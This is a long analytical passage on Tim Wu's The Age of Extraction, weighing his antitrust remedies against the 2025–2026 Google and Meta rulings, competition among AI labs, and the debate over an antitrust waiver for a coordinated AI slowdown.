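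But attachment would protect OpenAI as well as Google. If a new lab displaced the old platforms and its users then found leaving too painful, it could start extracting more from them, and the hopeful future would become the bad one with a different company in control. Wu's account of Google, which began with good intentions, gives good reason to expect this. He blames the change on Google's founders, who promised investors in 2004 that they would not maximise profit, yet set up an ordinary corporation that shareholders could push into doing so. He contrasts them with Jimmy Wales, who made Wikipedia a non-profit. His host Luigi Zingales replied that OpenAI had also been a non-profit and had just obtained permission to become a for-profit company. Wu conceded that a company might need both good intentions and the right structure.

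Wu also predicts how each future would affect work. If the platforms win, he expects AI to become mainly a way of cutting staff. In the better future, he expects it to help workers do more, as the personal computer did. This link is doubtful, because an independent lab can make just as much money as Google by selling employers AI that replaces their employees.

### The remedies

The book's last chapter sets out remedies that Kim (2026) groups into five approaches in *Tim Wu, The Age of Extraction*. Some are available under existing law, and others would need a new statute.

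Wu's first remedy is **antitrust suits**. He says an anti-monopoly programme "takes away the most convenient tools for killing" competition, such as buying a challenger or paying distributors to shut it out, but he does not expect the suits to create competitors. Lowman complains that Wu lists the big cases without explaining how they would reduce extraction. The missing step seems to be that once a rival can reach customers, sellers can move to it, so a platform that keeps raising its fees will lose them.

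*The Age of Extraction* presents structural separation as "line of business" restrictions and quarantines, which would stop a company from using one monopoly to win the next, as the government stopped AT&T from doing.

**Neutrality rules** would let the platform stay in those businesses but require it to treat everyone alike. Wu coined the term "net neutrality" for one such rule, which bars internet providers from favouring some websites over others. In his conversation with Turner Lee, he imagined an electricity company that kept raising its prices and then let customers plug in only its own refrigerators. He said people accept this behaviour from tech platforms, though nobody would tolerate it from an electricity company.

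**Countervailing power**, a phrase from the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, means organising the people on the other side of the bargain. About a third of private-sector workers belonged to unions in 1953, when the country's largest companies faced its strongest unions. Wu suggests that Amazon's sellers might organise too. The Sherman Act's ban on price-fixing would be an obstacle, because the law treats even a one-person seller as a business. Wu recognises part of this difficulty, remarking that the idea of everyone being their own business has weakened sellers.

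#### Why Wu hesitates over utility regulation

Utility regulation goes further than neutrality because it usually caps what the company may charge. When Zingales told Wu that he did not seem very keen on it, Wu answered that he had become "increasingly converted" because the platforms are now mature and take so much. But he is nervous about letting officials set prices, a worry he attributes to growing up around economists in the 1980s and 1990s. He also fears that by regulating a monopoly he "will have reinforced and made untouchable a monopoly". He said an electric utility is hard to challenge today because it is almost part of the government.

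Wu floated a 30 percent cap on Amazon's take, which would raise the kettle seller's profit from $10 to $30. But a new marketplace charging 35 percent could draw sellers away from Amazon when Amazon takes 50 percent, and would have no fee advantage once Amazon takes 30. The cap would therefore help sellers immediately but make Amazon less likely to be replaced. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely a replacement was without the cap. For an online marketplace that has dominated for many years, the chance may be small enough to give up.

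Utility regulation looks like a much worse trade-off for AI. Wu would apply it where the technology is mature and companies take a large cut, and the AI labs' technology is changing too fast to meet the first condition. His fear of locking in an industry's current leaders also led him to oppose licences for AI in 2023.

#### The argument over interoperability

Zingales proposed making platforms connect with their competitors, which would avoid setting prices. He thinks the law can remove the pull of a large network, which people usually treat as a fact of technology. When telephones were new, customers could call only others on the same network, so everyone wanted to join the biggest. Today a Verizon customer can call an AT&T customer, and neither company gains much from being larger. He argued that if Facebook and X had to exchange messages with their competitors, people could leave without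 losing contact with their friends, and the threat of their leaving would restrain the companies.

Wu said economists are drawn to this idea "like moths toward a light". Amazon illustrates his worry about sabotage. If officials ordered it to let any delivery firm handle its orders, Amazon would still run the system that passes on each order, and it would have many ways to make an outside firm look slow. Wu had the same doubt about the court order requiring Google to share search data, since Google has a strong incentive to make the data useless. When Zingales raised separate ownership as an alternative, Wu agreed, calling himself "a huge believer in structural separation", and said that judges and regulators avoid it because they are cowards.

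Wu has the stronger practical argument, at least where no clean connection point exists. Interoperability would also do less for AI than for social media, because people who switch chatbots lose the record of their past conversations, not contact with their friends. A right to take that record elsewhere would therefore help them more than a duty on companies to connect their services.

### What Wu proposes for the frontier labs

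Wu's proposals for the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, mostly concern who may own them. He was most direct in the Boardroom interview, where he said, "No one should be allowed to buy the AI companies." He added that if he could redo the government's search case against Google, he would have kept Google out of AI and broken off its AI assets. On the Booth podcast he set a more modest test for the case, whether it would stop Google from forcing its Gemini models on everyone who deals with it. According to Feng, Wu also wants stricter separation in the book between the tech giants and the ownership of AI infrastructure.

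These remedies would not break up OpenAI or Anthropic. Wu wants to keep the labs independent of the platforms so that they can challenge them, and splitting up a lab would make it a weaker challenger. Google DeepMind is a harder case because it is a frontier lab inside a platform. Separating it would break up Google without dividing the lab.

Wu's idea of breaking off Google's AI assets fits his argument much better than his other idea, keeping Google out of AI altogether. Keeping Google out would remove one of the few companies able to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with his remark in the same interview that "what we want is a fight". Breaking off the assets would preserve the competitor, provided the new company could pay for computing power without Google's profits.

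Wu's ban on buying AI companies, as he states it, also doesn't cover other ways of controlling a lab. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI's Future* (2026) frames the issue as whether the labs will become independent competitors or stay dependent on the tech giants for money, technology and operations. A lab that rents its computers from Microsoft and gets much of its funding there may hesitate to compete with Microsoft, even if Microsoft doesn't own a majority of its shares. Wu is aware of this, since he spoke of Microsoft acquiring OpenAI "or otherwise" nullifying it.

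A purchase ban would be hardest to uphold in a crash. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler warns that unless regulators act first, dominant firms could absorb their rivals in a bust like those that hit the railroads. If a lab ran out of money and only Google or Amazon could afford to rescue it, a strict ban might force it to close. Officials could let the platform buy it instead, but the market would still lose an independent competitor.

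### Separating the layers of the AI supply chain

Other writers have worked out in more detail where the government might separate AI businesses. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman divide the AI supply chain into four layers (chips, cloud computing, models and applications). They propose borrowing tools from the regulation of railways and utilities, including structural separation between the layers and a duty to serve customers on equal terms.

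Separating cloud computing from models would bar a company that rents out computing power from owning a model developer. Google does both. When chips are scarce, such a company gains by serving its own lab before rival labs, and separate ownership would remove that incentive. This separation comes closest to what Wu wants for Google. The drawback is that labs need enormous sums, and cloud companies are among the few investors who can supply them. Banning minority stakes as well could leave the labs independent but short of money.

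The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry, makes a similar argument. In the Financial Times article *Competition authorities need to move fast and break up AI*, its managing director, a former adviser at the Federal Trade Commission, argues that Big Tech's dominance of the digital economy will become permanent unless regulators act. This argument, too, is aimed more at tech giants, including Microsoft and Google, than at the labs that depend on them.

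The problem is different between models and applications, where the labs themselves are the gatekeepers. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, describe start-ups that build products on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google while competing with those companies' own products. Developers paid more than $37 billion for access to models in 2025, three times as much as the year before. In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a coding tool that ran on its Claude models, after reports that OpenAI might buy it. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that a rival was about to buy.

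Ramzanali and Wheeler want neutrality rules between models and applications rather than separate ownership. Under such rules, Anthropic could keep Claude Code, its own coding product, but it could not charge competing products more, slow them down, cut them off for competing or use their data to copy them. A structural rule would make Anthropic sell Claude Code. It would affect OpenAI even more, because separating ChatGPT, an application, from its underlying models would split the company in two. Requiring separation between models and applications would therefore mean breaking up the labs, which goes well beyond Wu's plan to keep them independent.

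Neutrality looks like the better choice for now. Developers reach a model through a metered connection with a published price, and this boundary is much closer to the "natural break" Wu saw in the telephone network than anything inside Amazon. An inspector could send the same request from two accounts and compare the speed and quality of the answers. Windsurf is a slightly weak example of the danger because it could still buy from other developers, whereas a long-distance carrier had no other way to reach a Bell customer. Anthropic was also refusing to supply a company that its main competitor was likely to acquire, rather than an independent start-up.

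### Is antitrust enough?

Wu's critics on the left think he asks for too little. In *Is Antitrust Enough?*, an essay in The Nation, Eby (2026) argues that antitrust comes too late and does not address the causes of extraction. The government sued over Facebook's purchase of Instagram years after allowing it, and no lawsuit can bring back the sellers that Amazon's fees had already bankrupted. Baer and Wheeler, who are far from Eby politically, agree in *Too little, too late* that enforcement after the fact cannot keep pace with technology markets.

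Much of Wu's programme answers this objection. Neutrality rules, fee caps and line-of-business restrictions all apply before anyone proves harm, and the 1956 decree kept AT&T out of computing before it could dominate the industry. Eby mentions these measures when summarising the book, but most of his argument concerns lawsuits. However, most of these rules need new statutes, and Wu says there is no open-ended utility law to cover new platforms.

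Eby's next point, that antitrust victories merely move business from one giant to another, is harder to answer. When the European Union made Google offer Android users a choice of search engines, the places on the screen went to auction, which helped Microsoft's Bing and largely priced out smaller competitors such as DuckDuckGo. Unlike telephone wires, software and data can also be copied. If a court makes Google share its users' search data, Eby argues, more companies will exploit the same people.

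Wu has a good reply on fees. Two marketplaces competing for the same sellers will probably charge less than one, even if both belong to giants. Eby's argument is stronger on data and attention. Companies that live on advertising compete by holding people's attention longer and learning more about them, so a second Facebook might make matters worse. The same could be true of chatbots that compete for affection. Wu's suggested law against emotional manipulation would address this problem directly, unlike breaking up companies.

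Eby also thinks Wu starts the story of Google's decline too late. Venture capitalists invested in 1999 and expected a large return, so Google had to put growth above everything else long before it went public. Wu agrees that structure matters more than good intentions, but his remedies would not change how investors fund start-ups, and the frontier labs need far more investment than Google did. Eby would also put digital infrastructure under public ownership and end the current intellectual property system. He does not explain how a publicly owned platform would avoid the combination of state and economic power that Wu fears most.

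Eby's last objection is that Washington will never accept Wu's remedies, because large platforms help it gather intelligence, enforce sanctions and draw in foreign money. If American platforms shrank, Chinese ones might take their place. Wu's programme does not really address this objection, although Eby notes that the Trump administration has continued every major case against the tech companies. It has not continued all the smaller ones. By late 2025, according to a Public Citizen report that Feng cites, it had withdrawn or halted at least 45 of the 142 federal investigations and enforcement actions against technology companies that it inherited.

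## Courts, the AI market and the slowdown dispute, 2025–2026

Between September 2025 and September 2026, federal judges ruled on remedies for Google's monopolies in search and advertising technology, and on whether Meta had a monopoly. The government sought a breakup in all three cases, but the judges ordered none.

### The courts

#### Google search

In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, largely by paying companies such as Apple to make it their default search engine. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he refused in September 2025, partly because Google had not used Chrome to carry out the illegal restraints. He let Google keep paying for default placement as long as the deals were not exclusive, and ordered it to share some of its search data with competitors.

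Mehta wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". He thought the companies behind products like ChatGPT were better placed to challenge Google than any conventional search company had been for decades, and he was reluctant to reshape a market that might soon change by itself. In effect, he treated Wu's hopeful future for AI, in which chatbots displace the old platforms, as a reason to refuse the kind of remedy Wu favours. Montoya (2026) argues in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* that the opposite has happened since then, with Google building its own AI into search.

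Wu judged the case mainly by whether it would keep Google from imposing Gemini on everyone, and Mehta's order partly prevents this. It bans exclusive deals for Gemini as well as for search, and it bars Google from requiring phone makers to install Gemini to get its app store. Google could otherwise have secured Gemini's position the way it secured its search engine's. But Google can still put Gemini's answers at the top of its own search page without anyone's agreement.

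The court never considered anything close to Wu's idea of breaking off Google's AI assets. The Justice Department initially asked that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but dropped the request in March 2025.

#### Advertising technology

When someone opens a news page, the publisher's ad server offers the ad space, an exchange runs an auction, and buying tools place bids for advertisers. Google owns a leading product at each stage. In 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally tied its exchange, AdX, to its ad server, DFP. The government asked her to make Google sell both. In September 2026 she refused, calling a sale "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*.

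Brinkema thought a breakup would be too complex, and she accepted Google's argument that courts do not order divestitures in tying cases. She also criticised the government for not having a buyer ready. Montoya objects that interested companies had testified but could not commit to buying AdX before inspecting it. ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business but spares it* (2026) reports Google's estimate that the exchange technology handles 55 million requests a second. The objection is fair, because nobody would buy such a system without inspecting it.

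AI also counted against a breakup in the advertising case. Brinkema wrote that it could "threaten the stability and growth" of display advertising on the open web. This reasoning is weaker here than in the search case. A chatbot can take searches away from Google, but in advertising the main threat is to publishers, who lose visitors when a chatbot answers the question first. The market would shrink, and Google would keep the same control over what was left. At most, this suggests that a long and expensive breakup is not worth the trouble in a declining market.

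Brinkema ordered Google to make DFP work as well with competing exchanges as it does with AdX, and to share auction data with them in real time. AdWords, Google's most popular buying tool, may not steer bids to AdX unless this serves the advertiser's goals. A monitor and a technical committee will oversee these rules for six years, though the government had asked for fifteen. The rules on data sharing and interoperability do not apply to DV360, the tool that large advertisers use.

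#### Whether conduct remedies are enough

Justice Department lawyers had warned that if Google kept its advertising technology, it could manipulate its algorithms "in ways too difficult to detect". Wu has the same worry about any order that leaves a platform running a system its competitors depend on. The head of PubMatic, a competing advertising company, is more hopeful and says the order opens both sides of the market for the first time in about 15 years. His optimism is unsurprising because PubMatic stands to gain from the order, but the company would also have good reason to complain if Google cheated.

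Ad auctions are probably one of the better settings for a conduct remedy, because they leave records that a monitor can check. But a small change to an auction's rules could favour AdX and still have a plausible technical excuse, so the monitor would have to distinguish such changes from those made for real technical reasons.

Critics of the rulings disagree about who is to blame. Hendrix (2026), in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup*, interviewed Barry Lynn, who runs the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group funded largely by foundations. Lynn accused both judges of cowardice, the charge Wu makes against judges and regulators who avoid structural separation. Mihir Kshirsagar, a former enforcement lawyer who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, blamed the enforcers. He said the government had no engineers who could convincingly rebut Google's claim that separating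 its systems was next to impossible. He also found it odd that Google would need so long to rewrite its advertising software when it advertises Gemini as a superb programmer.

Kshirsagar's explanation is more useful, and Lynn agreed with much of it. It also exposes a gap in Wu's programme. Wu calls breakups effectively "self-executing", but someone must first show a judge where to divide the company, and in these cases the defendant knew far more about that than the government did.

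Lynn still counts the lawsuits as a large victory because he thinks they stopped Google from making a series of disruptive takeovers. Wu makes a similar argument about the old suit against IBM. Lynn may be right about some deals, but in March 2025, while both cases were under way, Google agreed to buy the security company Wiz for $32 billion, the largest purchase in its history.

#### Why the government lost to Meta

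The FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, in 2020 to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025. The FTC had defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which left out TikTok and YouTube. Boasberg found that people spent only 17 percent of their time on Facebook, and 7 percent of their time on Instagram, looking at friends' posts. They spent much of the rest watching videos like those on TikTok and YouTube. Once he counted those companies as competitors, the FTC could not prove that Meta had a monopoly. The law required a current monopoly, so he did not have to decide whether Meta had one when it bought Instagram in 2012.

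The consumer welfare standard did not cause the FTC's defeat. Wu's alternative test also asks whether the accused has enough market power to affect competition, and the FTC would have had the same trouble proving that. The delay hurt the FTC more, because TikTok arrived in the eight years between the Instagram deal and the lawsuit. The case is good evidence for Baer and Wheeler's view that after-the-fact enforcement is too slow for technology markets. A lawsuit over AI models on the same timetable would end after the market had changed greatly. Wu's proposal to bar anyone from buying the AI companies avoids this problem because it would apply before a purchase and would not require proving a monopoly years later.

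### The AI market

If AI is already competitive, Wu's remedies may be unnecessary. Goldstein and Salib make the most detailed argument for this view in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026). They argue mainly against Narechania and Sitaraman, whose plan to separate the AI supply chain goes further than Wu's.

#### Cheap followers

A natural monopoly exists when one firm can supply the whole market for less than two firms could. Railways are the usual example, because a second track between the same towns is expensive to build and adds little. AI looks similar at first, because OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4 but spends almost nothing to answer one more question.

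Goldstein and Salib reply that the second track keeps getting cheaper. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, a $100 million model costs $50 million to match after eight months and $12.5 million after two years. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, beat that rate in late 2024, when it reported training a model well ahead of GPT-4 for just over $5 million. That figure excludes the research that made the cheap training possible, but the published figure for GPT-4 also excludes research costs.

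Imitation is also cheap because quality rises slowly with spending. If each step up in quality takes ten times as much computing power, a company that stays one step behind the leader needs only a tenth as much. Goldstein and Salib put the followers about six months behind the leaders and expect this gap to continue, so any period of monopoly pricing should be short.

Prices have fallen, as they would predict. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) that customers fed into its o3 model. In August it charged $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5. That eightfold drop somewhat overstates the decline, since the price of the text the models write fell only fourfold, from $40 to $10, but even that is remarkable within a few months.

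They also doubt that popular models will pull ahead by collecting more user data. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, which trains a model on problems with checkable answers, so progress depends more on engineers building good problems than on having the most customers. Their doubt may be overstated, because a company whose coding tool has millions of users can see which problems are worth training on.

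#### Whether six months matters

A cheap follower limits the leader's prices only if customers will accept the older model. Some clearly will, but developers paid billions of dollars for access to models in 2025 even though capable free ones were available, so many of them evidently thought the best models were worth paying for. Goldstein and Salib themselves count only three frontier companies, or perhaps three and a half. Followers also depend on companies such as DeepSeek continuing to publish their models.

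Easy switching helps more. A software company can often move to another developer's model by changing its connection and retesting its product, so a lab risks losing customers if it raises prices, even when it has few competitors. Switching offers less protection to people whose chatbot has stored years of their conversations.

#### Who pays for the labs

Goldstein and Salib's best evidence against Wu is the history of Google. In 2017 Google had the money and the computers, and its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it. Wu would answer that antitrust scrutiny stopped the platforms from buying them. We can't know what would have happened without that scrutiny, but Google's lead was less secure than Wu suggests when he compares dominant firms to Kronos swallowing his children.

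The platforms helped fund the challengers. Goldstein and Salib think this is unimportant, because investment money usually comes from companies that have already succeeded, and no investor, including Microsoft, owns the labs outright. They note that Microsoft and OpenAI quarrel as often as they cooperate.

A company can also influence a lab without owning it. FTC staff reported in January 2025 that the big cloud companies that invested in OpenAI and Anthropic required the labs to spend much of the money on the investors' cloud services. Amazon, long an investor in Anthropic, joined a $110 billion funding round for OpenAI in February 2026, so it now has a stake in both. The successors to Standard Oil also had owners in common, and they hardly competed. OpenAI and Anthropic do compete, but Amazon gains little from a price war between them.

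The complaint in *Bryant et al v Microsoft Corporation* (2025), filed in October, alleges that Microsoft used an early agreement to restrain OpenAI and that this raised the price of ChatGPT. It says OpenAI's prices were 100 to 200 times its competitors' during a price war in February 2025. These are allegations, and price per token is a crude way to compare models of different quality. According to Reuters' *AI users sue Microsoft in antitrust class action over OpenAI deal* (2025), the complaint says the restraint eased in June 2025, when OpenAI began buying computing power from Google. If so, OpenAI became less dependent on Microsoft by becoming a customer of Google, and both companies sell chatbots that compete with ChatGPT.

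Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips, cloud computing and the effects of one company owning several layers out of their analysis. Their evidence therefore counts against capping the labs' prices or splitting up the labs, neither of which Wu proposes. It does little to show whether Google, Amazon and Microsoft have too much control over the computers that every lab needs. The investment ties and cloud contracts give Wu reasonable grounds for concern about that control, although they are clearer evidence of dependence than of harm.

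Some of the evidence on competition comes from interested groups. Goldstein and Salib cite the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members include Google and Amazon, for examples of successful new entrants. Both authors have roles at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that has received large grants from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. This connection is remote, and readers can check the argument without considering it.

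### Safety and the slowdown

Wu has said of AI that "what we want is a fight". Many people who worry about AI, including some who run the labs, think competition is what makes it dangerous. If two labs each plan three months of safety tests on a new model and one cuts its tests to a month, that lab reaches customers first and earns money it can spend on its next model. The other lab knows this and is tempted to cut its own tests, even if both prefer the slower schedule. In July 2026, employees of several leading labs signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

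Companies with fewer competitors are not necessarily more careful. The New Haven Railroad was nearly a monopoly when its cost-cutting led to fatal wrecks. Wu's remedies would also change the number of competing labs less than the objection assumes, since separating DeepMind from Google would leave as many frontier labs as before. But without Google's profits, DeepMind would need revenue sooner and might rush more. The objection is partly valid against Wu's remedies, but much weaker than it would be against a plan to break up the labs themselves.

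#### The request for antitrust relief

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned of a commercial "race to the bottom" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The labs cannot safely agree among themselves to do this, because such an agreement could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

The Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, claiming that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Court held that competitors cannot defend such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Two labs that warn each other about a newly discovered danger are probably within the law, but an agreement to hold back their next models for six months would be much more like the engineers' ban on price bidding.

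Amodei therefore asked the government to mediate discussions between the labs or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported his proposals the same day, September 12. Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for more than this, a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. A waiver for conversations would be much easier to justify than one for agreements about when to release products.

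Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies on behalf of subscribers nationwide. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs treat the public statements of September 12 as the core of an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a lab slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. The case looks weak, since executives who praise an essay have not obviously agreed to do anything, but it shows why a cautious lawyer would want a waiver first.

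#### How officials and lawyers responded

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he thought the companies wanted barriers to entry to protect them from challengers. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican critic of the tech industry, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

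Ferguson's argument resembles the one Wu made against AI licences in 2023. But Wu does not appear to have taken a public position on the labs' request, and his view of licences does not show whether he would support a narrow waiver for safety talks.

Antitrust specialists were less hostile to cooperation but hardly more supportive of an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel of experts and published their answers anonymously in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The panel was not a representative sample. Most respondents opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. The same respondent warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

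A review letter seems a sensible answer to Amodei's narrow request. The labs could describe what they wanted to discuss and leave out prices and release dates. A letter would not help much with an agreed slowdown, whose whole purpose is to restrain competition.

#### The antimonopoly replies

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor and antimonopoly writer, argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that companies can share safety information without immunity from laws against collusion. She wants to rely on stronger versions of existing law, especially liability for dangerous products. Lawsuits made cars safer and forced drug companies to disclose risks that regulators had missed. She also wants state attorneys general and private citizens to be able to sue, so that others can still enforce the law if the industry captures the federal government.

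This last point is good, but Teachout expects too much of liability. She says that investors will not fund a company once it discloses that its product could destroy civilisation, but Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $380 billion, after Amodei had warned about catastrophe for years. A company of that size also could not pay for a disaster costing several trillion dollars, so it would have too little financial reason to prevent the damage it could never pay for. Victims of the worst disasters might not survive to sue.

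In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the request for an exemption a "ruse", but they propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that the commercial race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has an interest in everyone slowing down together. Its warnings may still be true, but that interest is a good reason to let somebody else set the terms.

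Amodei moved closer to this position in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. If Congress imposed the same wait on every lab, none could gain by skipping it, and the labs would not need to agree among themselves, which would remove most of the antitrust problem. Ferguson's worry about barriers to entry would remain, because a 90-day wait is harder on a new lab with one model and little cash than on Google.
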